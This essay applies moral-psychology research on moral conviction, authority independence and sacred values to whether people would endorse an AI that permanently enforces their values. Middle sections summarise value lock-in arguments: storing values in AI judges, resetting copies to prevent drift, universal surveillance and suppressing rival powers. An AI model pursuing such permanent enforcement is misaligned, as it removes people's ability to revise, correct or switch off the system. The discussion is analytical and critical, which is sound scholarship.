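# Moral conviction, sacred values and the willingness to impose one's values through AI

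## What it would mean to endorse an AI that enforces one's own values for good

Moral psychologists have spent decades studying people who hold a value firmly, asking such questions as whether they would give it up for money, how they treat those who reject it, and whether they want the law to make everyone live by it. Most of this work has concerned politics and religion, but the questions now apply to AI too. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that sufficiently advanced AI could enforce a set of values on everyone indefinitely. Whether anyone would use it that way depends partly on whether people want their own values to be imposed on others and made permanent.

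Suppose a woman believes that abortion kills a child, and someone offers her an AI system that would permanently end abortion everywhere. The system would monitor clinics and drug shipments and prevent every abortion, and no parliament, court or later generation could switch it off or change its instructions. Her neighbour, who believes that abortion bans violate women's rights over their own bodies, is offered a system that would block every restriction on abortion in every country and would be just as impossible to switch off or change.

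In ordinary politics, even hard-fought results can be reversed. In November 2026, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026), Missouri voters rejected a ban on most abortions, voters in Virginia and Nevada put abortion rights into their state constitutions, and Idaho voters kept a ban on nearly all abortions. Nevada's amendment had already passed in 2024 but needed a second win to change the constitution. A constitutional amendment is about the most durable rule American voters can make, yet the losing side in each state can still campaign to reverse the result, a chance that either neighbour's machine would take away.

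### Five parts that can come apart

Anyone who says yes to such an offer accepts five things at once:

- The values are the person's own.
- Other people have to comply, whether or not they agree.
- A machine does the enforcing.
- The arrangement is permanent.
- It binds the person's own later self.

Permanent enforcement here means that an AI makes everyone comply with one person's or group's values, and that nobody can revise those values later. People can accept some parts of this without the others. A man who thinks abortion is wrong can still vote against a ban because he doesn't want to force others to comply. A voter who loses a referendum but thinks everyone should obey the resulting law accepts compulsion for values she does not share.

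The choice of enforcer is a separate matter. One supporter of a ban may want police, prosecutors and juries to apply it because they can show leniency in hard cases, while another may prefer a machine because it would apply the ban without exception. The enforcer also affects how long a rule lasts. Human officials waver and sometimes turn on the regime they serve. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. If they are right, permanence may depend on AI enforcement, though a person could want AI enforcement for only a limited period, such as five years.

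A person can make an arrangement permanent for others without binding their own later self. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long essay on how AI could make institutions last, that an institution could be closed to every source of change except the decisions of a few named people. A ruler who kept the power to switch the institution off would make it final for everybody but himself. People without power can also bind themselves while binding nobody else. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines people using future technology to make their own views permanent. A religious zealot might choose a certainty that no new evidence could shift, or a partisan might make a party preference irrevocable to prove his loyalty. MacAskill suspects that social pressure could push people who are not extremists to do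 the same.

The list should include the later self separately because priorities change. A Pew Research Center poll cited by The Salt Lake Tribune found that 46% of voters called abortion "very important" in October 2026, down from 56% at the 2022 midterms. This does not show that anyone changed sides, but the issue's importance to voters shifted within four years, and the AI would enforce its user's values "for ever".

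Most studies measure only the first two parts. Researchers who study moral conviction, a person's belief that a particular attitude of theirs reflects fundamental right and wrong, usually ask about existing disputes and how to treat people on the other side. When they ask about a law, it is an ordinary one that officials enforce and a later majority can repeal. Nobody appears to have asked people about all five parts in a single question. The existing answers are still informative, because someone who rejects compulsion as such will not accept permanent compulsion by a machine. But support for enforcement by AI could exceed support for ordinary laws, since a person who opposes a ban because the police would apply it unfairly might accept one enforced by a machine she trusted.

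### Why permanence counts as a technical possibility

Value lock-in is the usual name for a state in which some set of values controls the future and can no longer be changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case that AI could cause it. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, a group could store its values without loss, build an institution that pursues them faithfully, and protect that institution against everyone else.

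Values stored as written rules have gaps. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that later technology created, and a rule about abortion would have the same problem with artificial wombs. The proposed remedy is to store a mind instead of a text. An AI system could spend a long time with the founders, learning what they meant in many awkward cases, and then judge new ones. Computers can preserve such a system almost perfectly. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among three copies has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong there, and a vote among five has about a 0.001% chance. If the copies are kept on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

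Faithful pursuit is harder because an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues list several countermeasures. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original judge for each difficult case, brief several copies differently and have them compare conclusions, or keep resetting its working systems to a state it has already tested. It could also stop the judges from hearing an argument that kept unsettling them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical inquiry altogether, which might allow even an incoherent set of values to survive.

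An institution that used AI to enforce a set of values permanently would have to dominate any rivals to protect itself. "AGI and Lock-In" argues that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions, with alien civilisations the most likely threat. Its loyal AI systems could far outnumber humans and watch every person individually. The paper suggests that much less would be enough, mainly preventing others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

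Such an institution could preserve very different values. The paper's examples include reverence for a particular religion and democratic control of future decisions. The same techniques could therefore protect a way of changing course. According to the paper, it is plausibly good to have institutions that resist all sources of change except a few endorsed ones, such as voting or moral reflection. Someone who turned down the abortion machine might accept such an institution.

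Their formal definition reflects this breadth. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors could end up adopting many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition does not require that change be impossible. They acknowledge as a drawback that it covers both a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions and a thoughtful society that could still change its mind but almost certainly won't. Permanent enforcement of one's own values falls under the first case. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for a process in which chatbots and their users learn from each other until their shared beliefs harden. This is even further from permanent enforcement, because it can happen without anyone endorsing or enforcing anything.

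Finnveden and colleagues regard the storage and protection parts of the argument as solid but are less sure about drift, since they have no argument that rules out every source of it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), is much more doubtful. He observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values still change a great deal. So do the values in computer software, which also "rots". He sees no good reason to expect one power to take over the world and freeze its values unless a single AI races ahead of everyone else, which he also doubts will happen.

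His comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because an AI, unlike a nation's citizens, can be restored from a backup copy. His comparison with software is better, at least for AI systems that keep learning on the job, and it leaves real doubt about whether anyone could build an AI that enforces the same values for millions of years. That doubt matters less for psychology, because people can want permanence and act on that wish whether or not engineers can supply it.

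*AGI and Lock-in* makes almost no claim about whether people want to enforce their values permanently. It argues that doing so is feasible, and allows that "almost no humans" might build an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to exert lasting control once they can. In the Forethought essay, he supports this with historical cases such as Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and Mary I's burning of Protestants in England a few years before Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. These cases show that rulers will kill to suppress rival beliefs. However, rulers are an unusual sample, and none of these could have permanently prevented themselves from changing course. MacAskill also gives a reason that might tempt ordinary people, which is that leaving one's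 values unprotected can seem reckless if fascists might one day take over.

He also points out that a government that secures its power for ten years could use the time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. People might therefore never face the choice as starkly as the two neighbours did, and a survey question containing the words "for ever" would fail to identify someone who would have agreed to every extension.

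### How to read the evidence

Many findings in this field are correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two things rise and fall together. A correlation can show which people endorse something more, but not how many people endorse it, and the two are easy to confuse.

An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose that 5% of people with weak moral conviction would endorse permanent enforcement, and 15% of people with strong conviction. Conviction then triples endorsement, which would make a striking headline. Yet 85% of the strongly convinced refuse. Now invent a second population in which 85% of the weakly convinced endorse it and 95% of the strongly convinced. If each population divides equally into weak and strong, the figures are:

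| Invented population | Weak conviction, endorse | Strong conviction, endorse | Everyone, endorse | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% | 10% | 0.17 |
| B | 85% | 95% | 90% | 0.17 |

The correlation is identical in both populations. With two groups of equal size, it equals half the gap between their endorsement rates, divided by the square root of *e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the overall share that endorses. For both populations that is 0.05 divided by 0.3. A researcher who reported only the correlation would therefore miss that the great majority of population B would switch the machine on, while the great majority of population A would reject it.

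Low support would not settle the matter either. In population A, three in four endorsers are strongly convinced, so a movement that recruited strongly convinced people would attract a disproportionate number of endorsers. In practice, the support that matters is among people who might control such a system, and general surveys hardly reach them.

People also don't always act as they say they would. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared hypothetical moral choices with real ones across two studies and found that the real decisions could "dramatically contradict" the imagined ones. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025) describes a similar split over the footbridge dilemma, where pushing one man to his death would save several others. Most people's judgments followed the rule against killing, but their actions favoured saving the greater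 number. But another review, *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), calls the evidence that dilemma answers predict real behaviour "rather mixed" and notes that many studies relied on a single answer and a single act, both of which carry a lot of measurement error. A single survey question about AI would have the same problem.

Nobody can observe how people would respond to a real offer of permanent enforcement, because nobody has such an AI to offer. The nearest real act is a vote like those of November 2026, which binds other people but leaves the rule open to repeal. It is also unclear whether questionnaires would overstate or understate real support. Because their answers have no consequences, respondents can say yes to show how strongly they feel. They can say no just as easily, and might decide differently if they could actually switch the system on and their opponents were about to win. In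 the second study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, answers to a hypothetical problem moved step by step towards real behaviour as participants received more context. This suggests that answers should be more trustworthy when the question spells out the surveillance, the missing off switch and the chance that respondents will later change their minds than when it merely asks whether AI ought to protect unborn life, or a woman's right to choose.

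## Moral conviction: attitudes held as matters of right and wrong

Two people can give the same answer to a survey question for quite different reasons. In an example from Luttrell and Togans (2021), one person is against eating meat because she thinks meat production is immoral, and another is against it because he doesn't like the taste. Only the first is likely to object to other people eating meat, and only she might be tempted to use AI to stop them.

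The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators have studied moral convictions since the early 2000s. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, treat conviction as a feature of a single attitude, not of the whole person, so someone can have a strong moral conviction about abortion and none about income tax.

Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people how much their feelings about a given issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". Some versions add an item about moral principles. People answer on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

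This method relies on people's own reports of whether their attitudes are moral. Skitka and her co-authors accept that people often can't explain why an attitude is moral, but think people have little trouble recognising that it is. Even children of 39 months can tell a moral wrong from a broken convention. A sceptic could reply that adults have motives small children lack, so a man who feels strongly about gun rights may call the feeling moral because that sounds better.

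Asking people whether they see an issue in moral terms is still better than guessing. Stanley Milgram concluded from his obedience experiments that few people can resist an authority who tells them to violate basic moral standards, but he never asked his participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms. A study of the 2004 US presidential election treated abortion and gay marriage as the moral issues and the Iraq war and the economy as the non-moral ones, again without asking the voters, many of whom presumably had moral views about the war.

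### Preference, convention and conviction

Skitka's group explains its findings with the domain theory of attitudes, which separates moral convictions from preferences and conventions. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, illustrate the theory with legal marijuana. Someone who supports legalisation because he enjoys the drug has a preference, and he probably wouldn't end a friendship over it. Someone who supports it because so many American states have already legalised it is following a convention. Someone who believes legalisation is morally right has a moral conviction, and its rightness seems as plain to her as 2 + 2 = 4.

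Conventions can involve right and wrong too, but they apply only in particular places. Americans think it is wrong to drive on the left in the United States but fine in Britain. An authority can also change a convention, as a parliament would if it moved traffic to the other side of the road. By contrast, according to the theory, people expect their moral convictions to hold everywhere and don't think a court or legislature can make them false. The theory also predicts that people feel obliged to act on these convictions, resist changing them and have little patience with anyone who disagrees.

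Preference, convention and moral conviction give people different reasons to want enforcement. A man who merely prefers that marijuana be legal gains little from forcing legalization on Japan. A woman who follows a convention might want the rule kept at home for as long as it remains the custom. Only a moral conviction naturally implies that the rule should apply to everyone, everywhere, always. Moral conviction is a matter of degree, so most real attitudes fall somewhere in between.

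An attitude can be strong without being moral. Psychologists usually judge an attitude's strength by how extreme, certain or important it is, and a football fan's loyalty can be all three. When the research programme began, Skitka and Houston (2001) acknowledged in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence* that nobody had yet clearly established that moral conviction had any effect beyond that of strength. Later studies measured both, and conviction usually still predicted people's reactions after the researchers allowed for strength. In some data the two even predicted opposite reactions. The Pew poll on how important voters found abortion therefore can't show whether their moral conviction about it weakened.

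Moral foundations theory, probably the best-known account of moral disagreement, defines morality in advance as a set of concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Researchers then measure how much each person endorses them. *Varieties of Values* (Jung and Clifford, 2025) tested whether people see these as the moral values. In the study, 863 Americans from a nationally representative panel responded to statements about 21 values and said how closely each answer was connected to their fundamental beliefs about right and wrong.

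Among people who endorsed the values, the moral foundations averaged 3.95 on the five-point scale. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values averaged 3.58, and a set of political values such as equality and limited government averaged 3.66. So people tend to moralize the values in the theory, but they moralize other values too. Authority, one of the foundations, scored 3.53, while conformity, from Schwartz's list, scored 4.02. *Values in Context* (2025) suggests that authority may belong with convention rather than morality. It adds that the foundations may be better at predicting which side people take than whether they regard their position as a moral conviction.

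We can't tell from the topic alone who holds a moral conviction about it, which matters for permanent enforcement. People could want a machine to enforce almost anything, including gun control or a meat ban, and someone whose religion condemns abortion may feel no personal moral stake in the issue.

### Truth, obligation and compromise

G. Scott Morgan and Skitka tested the claim that people treat their moral convictions as facts. They asked participants about issues such as capital punishment, immigration and same-sex marriage, and measured how much each person saw their position as objectively true and as applying to everyone. Across 21 issues pooled from three studies, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with perceived objectivity and at 0.44 with perceived universality. These correlations are large for this kind of research, and they held when the researchers controlled for attitude strength.

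Skitka and colleagues describe universal truths as applying across times as well as places and cultures, so the finding bears more directly on permanence than most do. But people can believe that something will always be true without wanting to impose that belief on others. They think 2 + 2 will equal 4 in a thousand years without wanting to build a machine that makes people say so. A person can also be sure that slavery will always be wrong and trust later generations to see it for themselves.

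A sense of obligation might fill part of that gap. The more moral conviction people have about an issue, the less choice they feel they have in decisions about it. Morgan ran three studies on American campuses to find out why people with stronger convictions were more willing to take part in activism. The studies covered disputes over a strike by graduate assistants, a faculty union and a compulsory graduation test. Felt obligation helped to explain the link in all three studies, and anticipated pride helped in one. Loyalty to the group, fear of later regret and the belief that action would work did not explain it in any of them.

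People with stronger moral convictions feel more negative towards their political opponents, largely because they think everyone has a moral duty to support the right side. A meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, covered 39,085 cases and found that moral conviction was also associated with voting and activism, equally on the left and the right. The review *Social movements and collective behavior* reports another meta-analysis, of 36 studies, which found a correlation of 0.36 between taking part in protests and moral conviction or obligation.

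If the woman from the first section feels she has no choice about opposing abortion, she may see turning down the machine as wrong in itself, since every later abortion would be one she could have prevented. This is an extrapolation, because a protest tries to change other people's minds or put pressure on a government, and people who feel obliged to march may not feel obliged to take the decision away from everybody else.

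Moral conviction also makes people less willing to compromise. Timothy Ryan found that people who moralize a political issue view proposed compromises on it less favorably and give less support to candidates who are willing to negotiate. Andrew Delton, Peter DeScioli and Ryan then adapted economic games to resemble political bargaining. Players with moral convictions about the issue took more aggressive positions and compromised less when they thought the other player disagreed. Someone with a moral conviction against abortion might see little appeal in an AI that enforced a ban for only ten years, or a ban with exceptions, even if the alternative was no ban.

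### When the outcome outweighs the procedure

People usually accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure behind it was fair. Psychologists call this the fair process effect, and it helps explain why the losers of an election accept the result. It should also count heavily against permanent enforcement by an AI, which would give most of the people under it no say and no appeal. However, a series of experiments suggests that the effect weakens or disappears when people are already sure which outcome is right.

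Skitka and Houston first asked 61 students what a just trial requires. On a nine-point scale, the students' average agreement was above 7 with each statement that a just trial must reach the correct verdict. When asked whether they could tolerate some guilty people going free for lack of proof, they averaged 5.08, close to the midpoint.

Another 136 students read a newspaper account of a man on trial for murdering a young couple during a burglary. In some versions he was clearly guilty, because he had bragged to friends about the crime. In others he was clearly innocent or his guilt was uncertain. The detective either was honest with the magistrate or lied to get a search warrant, and the trial ended in either conviction or acquittal. Whether the verdict matched the man's actual guilt or innocence accounted for 41% of the variation in how fair the students thought the verdict was. The detective's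 lie had no detectable effect on their ratings when they knew whether the man was guilty. It lowered ratings only when his guilt was uncertain, and that result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

In a more extreme test, the researchers told 123 students either that the man had been executed after a fair trial, or that a victim's father had shot him dead on his way into the courthouse. Students who knew he was guilty found his death about equally fair in both versions, and those who knew he was innocent found it about equally unfair. The trial made a difference only when students weren't sure whether he was guilty. On a scale from −4 to +4, those students gave the execution an average fairness rating of 0.35 and the shooting −1.29.

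When the students rated the process instead of the outcome, they still thought the trial was fairer than the shooting, whatever they knew about the man. But even these ratings depended more on his guilt or innocence, which accounted for 23% of the variation, than on the procedure, which accounted for 9%.

The shooting experiment had only about 20 students in each version, too few to rule out a modest effect of procedure on how fair they judged the outcome. The design also doesn't separate moral conviction from knowledge of who committed the crime. A trial is largely meant to find that out, so readers who already know have less use for one. They might not have cared about the procedure even without strong moral feelings about the case. The distinction may matter less for the abortion machine, since a person who is certain that abortion kills a child also thinks a vote or a court has nothing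 left to find out.

An experiment by Bauman and Skitka avoids the problem because it had no hidden fact to discover. Participants took part in a decision about dividing a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or conflicted with their views on abortion. Some had a say and others had none, and people generally thought that having a say was fairer. But among those with a strong moral conviction about abortion, how fair they found the decision depended only on which side the charity was on, not on whether they had a say.

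The same outlook appears to cover dishonest methods. Skitka's 2021 review, citing Mueller and Skitka (2018) and other studies, concludes that people tolerate "nearly any means, including lying and violence" that lead to morally preferred ends. This seems too sweeping. Someone can read that a grieving father has shot a murderer and find the result fair without approving of murder as a policy, let alone committing it. The narrower finding, that people with stronger moral conviction are more accepting of deception for their cause, is easier to believe.

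### Judging the authority by its answer

The pattern also appears in reactions to real institutions. In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Gonzales v. Oregon*, that states could decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. Before the ruling, Skitka's group had measured how legitimate people thought the Court was. The strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide predicted their reactions to the ruling better than their earlier opinion of the Court did, which suggests that they didn't take their moral lead from the Court. Opponents with strong convictions thought the decision unfair and not binding, and supporters with strong convictions thought it fair and binding, however legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. Their religious convictions didn't explain the result. A later study found the same pattern after the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

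Skitka uses the term authority independence to describe how people judge an authority by whether it reaches the right moral result, instead of relying on the authority to decide what is right. They don't necessarily dislike authority, but they object when it reaches a result they think is wrong. Skitka (2002) found that having a moral stake in abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought political institutions were, so long as those institutions posed no obvious threat to their position.

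Pressure from other people also has less effect on attitudes held with moral conviction. In a study that Novak and Skitka describe, students reported their views on torturing suspected terrorists at least a day before joining an online group discussion. Each student gave an opinion only after everyone else in the group had taken the opposite view. Students with stronger moral conviction resisted the majority more, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength. Novak and Skitka's own three studies, which covered six issues and included samples from the United States and India, suggest a reason. People with stronger convictions were more likely to say that the attitude expressed who they were as individuals, while wanting to express group membership had no additional predictive value. Still, other people have some influence, since believing that others agree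 makes a moral view seem more objective, according to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*.

Most of this evidence consists of ratings, but Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, tested for an effect on behaviour. They gave students a report about a doctor on trial for an illegal late-term abortion, then asked them to return a borrowed pen, which the researchers had numbered in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. When the jury found the doctor guilty, 25% of students with a strong pro-choice conviction kept the pen, compared with 4% of those without one. When the jury acquitted him, the figures were 0% and 15%. Whether the trial had been fair or rigged had no significant effect.

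The experiment is clever, but its percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The published figures work out to three of 12 students keeping the pen after the guilty verdict, compared with one of 28. The study also left out students with strong anti-abortion convictions because the campus had too few of them. In a second experiment, participants reported the result of a private coin toss that could earn them money. Among those who had just recalled somebody else's immoral act, 76% reported a win, compared with about 61% of those who had described an ordinary Tuesday. Mullen and Nadler compared each group with the 50% expected by chance, not with the other group, and with so few people the difference between the groups could easily be luck.

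Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler challenged this line of research in 2008, questioning whether moral convictions really override procedural fairness when people judge a decision or decide whether to accept it. Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* that they do. The two pairs disagreed partly about how to analyse the data. Skitka and Mullen maintained that, among people with strong convictions, opinions of the procedure's fairness formed before a decision had little or no effect on whether they later accepted the outcome or thought it fair. They conceded that those early opinions sometimes predicted how fair people thought the procedure was afterwards.

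That concession fits the shooting experiment, in which students still preferred a trial as a process. People with strong convictions can evidently recognize that a procedure was bad and still be content with its outcome. The reply's title, which includes the word "often", is also more careful than the claim that conviction makes procedure irrelevant.

More recent experiments favour Skitka and Mullen's side of the dispute. In Alam and Rai's *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025), 528 Americans read about a man whom the police had punished with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service for a peaceful protest. Half read that he was protesting against government corruption, and half that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty. Those who read about the corruption protest rated the police as much less legitimate (3.15 on average,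 against 4.50). They also said they would be less willing to obey the police in future, though this gap was smaller (4.78 against 5.49).

The two stories also differed in that the crowd in the park backed one protest and opposed the other. A later experiment addressed possible confounds of this kind and found the same pattern. In another, Alam and Rai also varied the police's reputation for fair procedure, and only moral agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey the law. The results also held among people with criminal records, and for a minor offence that participants felt less strongly about. If weak moral preferences are enough to affect willingness to obey, authority independence may be less specific to deep conviction than Skitka's theory implies. All five experiments measured what people said they would do.

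### Obeying an AI only while it is right

This research suggests that if the AI permanently enforced the woman's own view of abortion, she would probably be less troubled than most people that nobody had voted for it and her neighbour had no say. She might even think the process had been fair, as people in these studies tended to when they got the result they believed was right. Her conviction could make the imposed outcome seem legitimate to her even if nobody had argued that machines should rule.

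However, none of the experimenters told participants that the outcome could never be changed. The students who accepted the shooting of a guilty man still lived in a country with courts, which could protect them if someone accused them. A machine that removed every later procedure would also remove that protection, and some people with strong convictions might object to this even if they had accepted one unfair trial.

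Authority independence also makes her support for the AI unreliable. Suppose the designers had allowed abortion after rape, which she also considers killing. Going by the studies, she would judge the AI by its answer, as people judged the Supreme Court, and would stop regarding it as legitimate on that point. A government can amend the law to keep its supporters, but an AI that nobody can revise would have to satisfy them exactly from the beginning, and would start losing them as soon as a new case divided them.

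Her neighbour would reject it from the start. The resistance that psychologists have measured is mild, mostly low ratings and a few missing pens, and it would achieve little against a machine that watched everybody constantly. Resistance could matter much more before the machine was running, because somebody has to build it, pay for it and allow it to operate. People with rival convictions would have good reason to refuse, even if its makers had followed the rules.

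A person who trusts the right answer rather than the institution has a reason to want that answer put beyond the reach of institutions, including her own party and church. Authority independence could therefore make a permanently fixed AI more attractive to her, because its position would not change later. It could equally make her unwilling to let any machine settle moral questions. A survey could test this by offering people a choice between an AI fixed on their present view and one that takes instructions from a leader they admire. Skitka's work suggests that stronger conviction would make people more likely to choose the fixed AI, but it gives little idea of how many would rather have neither.

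### How attitudes gain and lose moral weight

Moral convictions can change, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make one permanent. Smoking was largely a matter of taste for Americans, but over the past 50 or 60 years they have steadily come to see it as more of a moral issue. People once advertised abortion services openly in the United States, and doctors and other trained practitioners pressed for the first restrictions largely to stop midwives and homeopaths from competing with them. By the time of Skitka and colleagues' review, only 31% of Americans said that abortion was not a moral issue.

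Moralization is the process by which an attitude gains moral weight. Most researchers expected either gut feeling or a perception of harm to drive it. Wisneski and Skitka tested this by showing people pictures of aborted foetuses, of unrelated disgusting things such as overflowing toilets, or of office furniture. They flashed some of the pictures too quickly for anyone to recognise. Moral conviction about abortion rose only among people who saw and recognised the foetuses, and disgust, rather than anger or judgments of harm, explained the increase. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) review this and related work in *Attitude moralization* and argue that it counts against theories that rely on unconscious intuition or on harm.

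Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found different results when they studied attitudes to eating meat. They followed students through a psychology course that emphasised animal welfare, and followed other adults who watched a series of videos about animal suffering. People came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue as they felt more disgust and guilt, but also as they recognised more harm and connected it to moral beliefs they already held. Some participants reacted against the message and came to see eating meat as less of a moral issue.

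Skitka's group reconciles the two by pointing to people's different starting points. Most Americans treat eating meat as a preference or a custom, so they first have to recognise that it might be a moral matter, which takes argument and time. Nearly everyone already knows that abortion is a moral issue for some people, so one vivid shock can strengthen a weak conviction. The explanation is plausible, but the group proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on a handful of studies about very few issues.

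Psychologists know much less about demoralization, in which an attitude loses moral weight. The best clues come from research on persuasion. Arguments about practical benefits and drawbacks tend not to sway people with strong moral convictions, but moral arguments for the other side sometimes do. There are also hints that moral convictions weaken when they conflict with people's financial interests. Someone trying to talk the woman out of her machine might therefore do better to argue that it is wrong to bind future generations than to warn her that the system could be expensive or unreliable.

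She may find it hard to imagine changing. As Novak and Skitka point out, people tend to feel that giving up their moral beliefs would mean no longer being themselves. That feeling could make a permanent arrangement look like a way of staying true to herself, although it is weak evidence of what she will believe at seventy. Skitka and her co-authors list how moral convictions develop over a lifetime among the field's open questions. If her conviction faded into a custom or a mild preference, the machine would go on preventing abortions with the same force as before.

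## Sacred values: commitments that people refuse to trade

Someone can give the highest answer to every question about moral conviction and still be willing to bargain. An opponent of abortion might accept a ban with an exception for rape if the other side agreed to pay for more maternity care. Researchers who study sacred values ask people whether they would accept such bargains. A sacred value is one that its holder says they would not trade for any amount of other goods. If the woman from the first section regards unborn life as sacred, it might seem that none of the machine's drawbacks could deter her, including the surveillance and the loss of every later generation's say.

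*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one to which a moral community attaches "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members won't compare it with ordinary goods. The value need not be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality for liberals and personal autonomy for radical libertarians.

Jonathan Baron, another psychologist, uses the term protected value. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values are absolute rules about what people may do, regardless of the consequences. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *The Problem with Morality*, treat sacred and protected values as the same thing, and think this research differs most from research on moral conviction in its method. Skitka's group asks people directly whether an attitude is moral, whereas Tetlock and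 Baron infer it from a refusal to trade, or from outrage when somebody else does.

### What an infinite price implies

Economists describe trade-offs with a rate of exchange, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. Someone who would work an extra hour for $20 but not for $19 values an hour of leisure at about $20. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) says that the rate for a protected value is infinite, because no amount of money makes up for even a small loss.

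Infinite values cause trouble for any government that tries to add up what its citizens want. Suppose it asks 1,000 people what an old forest is worth to them. If 999 say $20 and one says it is beyond price, the average is infinite, so that one person decides the matter for everybody. If a second person says the same about the jobs at the sawmill, the sum is undefined.

Baron and Spranca expected people who refuse to trade to show other peculiarities, and their five studies supported this. One is indifference to quantity. People with a protected value for forests are more likely than others to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. The effect may not be strong. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, varied the number of harmful acts instead of the amount of damage and found only a weak tendency to ignore the number.

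Protected values also make people object more to causing harm than to letting it happen. For example, a dam might threaten 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out two other species downstream. Someone who cared only about how many species survive would open it. People with a protected value for species are less willing to, since they would be destroying two species themselves. Ritov and Baron found this link between protected values and a dislike of harmful acts in three experiments. Baron and Leshner also found it, with a correlation of −0.35 between how many protected values people held and how much harm they would cause to prevent greater harm.

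The general preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts has held up well. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison and colleagues (2020) repeated a 1991 experiment in a preregistered study of 313 participants, who again judged harm more immoral when somebody caused it by acting than by failing to act. The study replicated only the basic asymmetry, so the evidence linking it to protected values still comes from the original studies.

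A rule about one's own acts is a strange basis for permanent enforcement. If the woman's rule is that she must never kill an unborn child, she can keep it by doing nothing. Switching on the machine is an act, and if the machine blocked emergency treatment and a mother and her baby both died, she would have helped to cause those deaths. If she leaves it off, she only fails to prevent abortions. Baron's examples include people who won't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if somebody else will buy them and the refusal protects no trees. They want to avoid taking part in the destruction, which is different from wanting to control what everyone else does. Many people want both, and *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (Baron, 2003) found some who would ban things even where they accepted that allowing them would turn out better.

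### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

People who hold sacred values object only to certain kinds of trade. Tetlock and colleagues call a trade routine if it exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house, and taboo if it sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, as when somebody sells a vote. They call it tragic if it sets two sacred values against each other, as when doctors can save only one of two children.

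In their first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students read about five routine deals, including paying a doctor or a cleaner, and nine taboo ones, which American law forbade or many people found offensive, such as buying organs, votes or the right to adopt an orphan. They said how angry each deal made them, whether it should be banned, and what they thought of anyone who would allow it. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones.

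Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of it. They reserved their anger for "moral busy bodies" who wanted to stop consenting adults from doing business. The analysis included only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists, so the exact differences between groups don't mean much, but what people consider taboo clearly varies with their political views.

Tetlock's theory also predicts moral cleansing, in which people who have merely thought about a taboo trade try to reaffirm their values. The students could offer to help a campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals were keener to help if they had already read the list of taboo deals (5.68 against 4.35 for those who had not yet read it), and so were conservatives (5.46 against 4.48). Reading the list made no difference to libertarians or Marxists. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the list may have persuaded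 the students that the people who wanted to sell babies were a serious political force, rather than making them feel morally contaminated.

The second experiment reveals more about how people expect a guardian of sacred values to think. Its 228 participants read a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he agonised over it.

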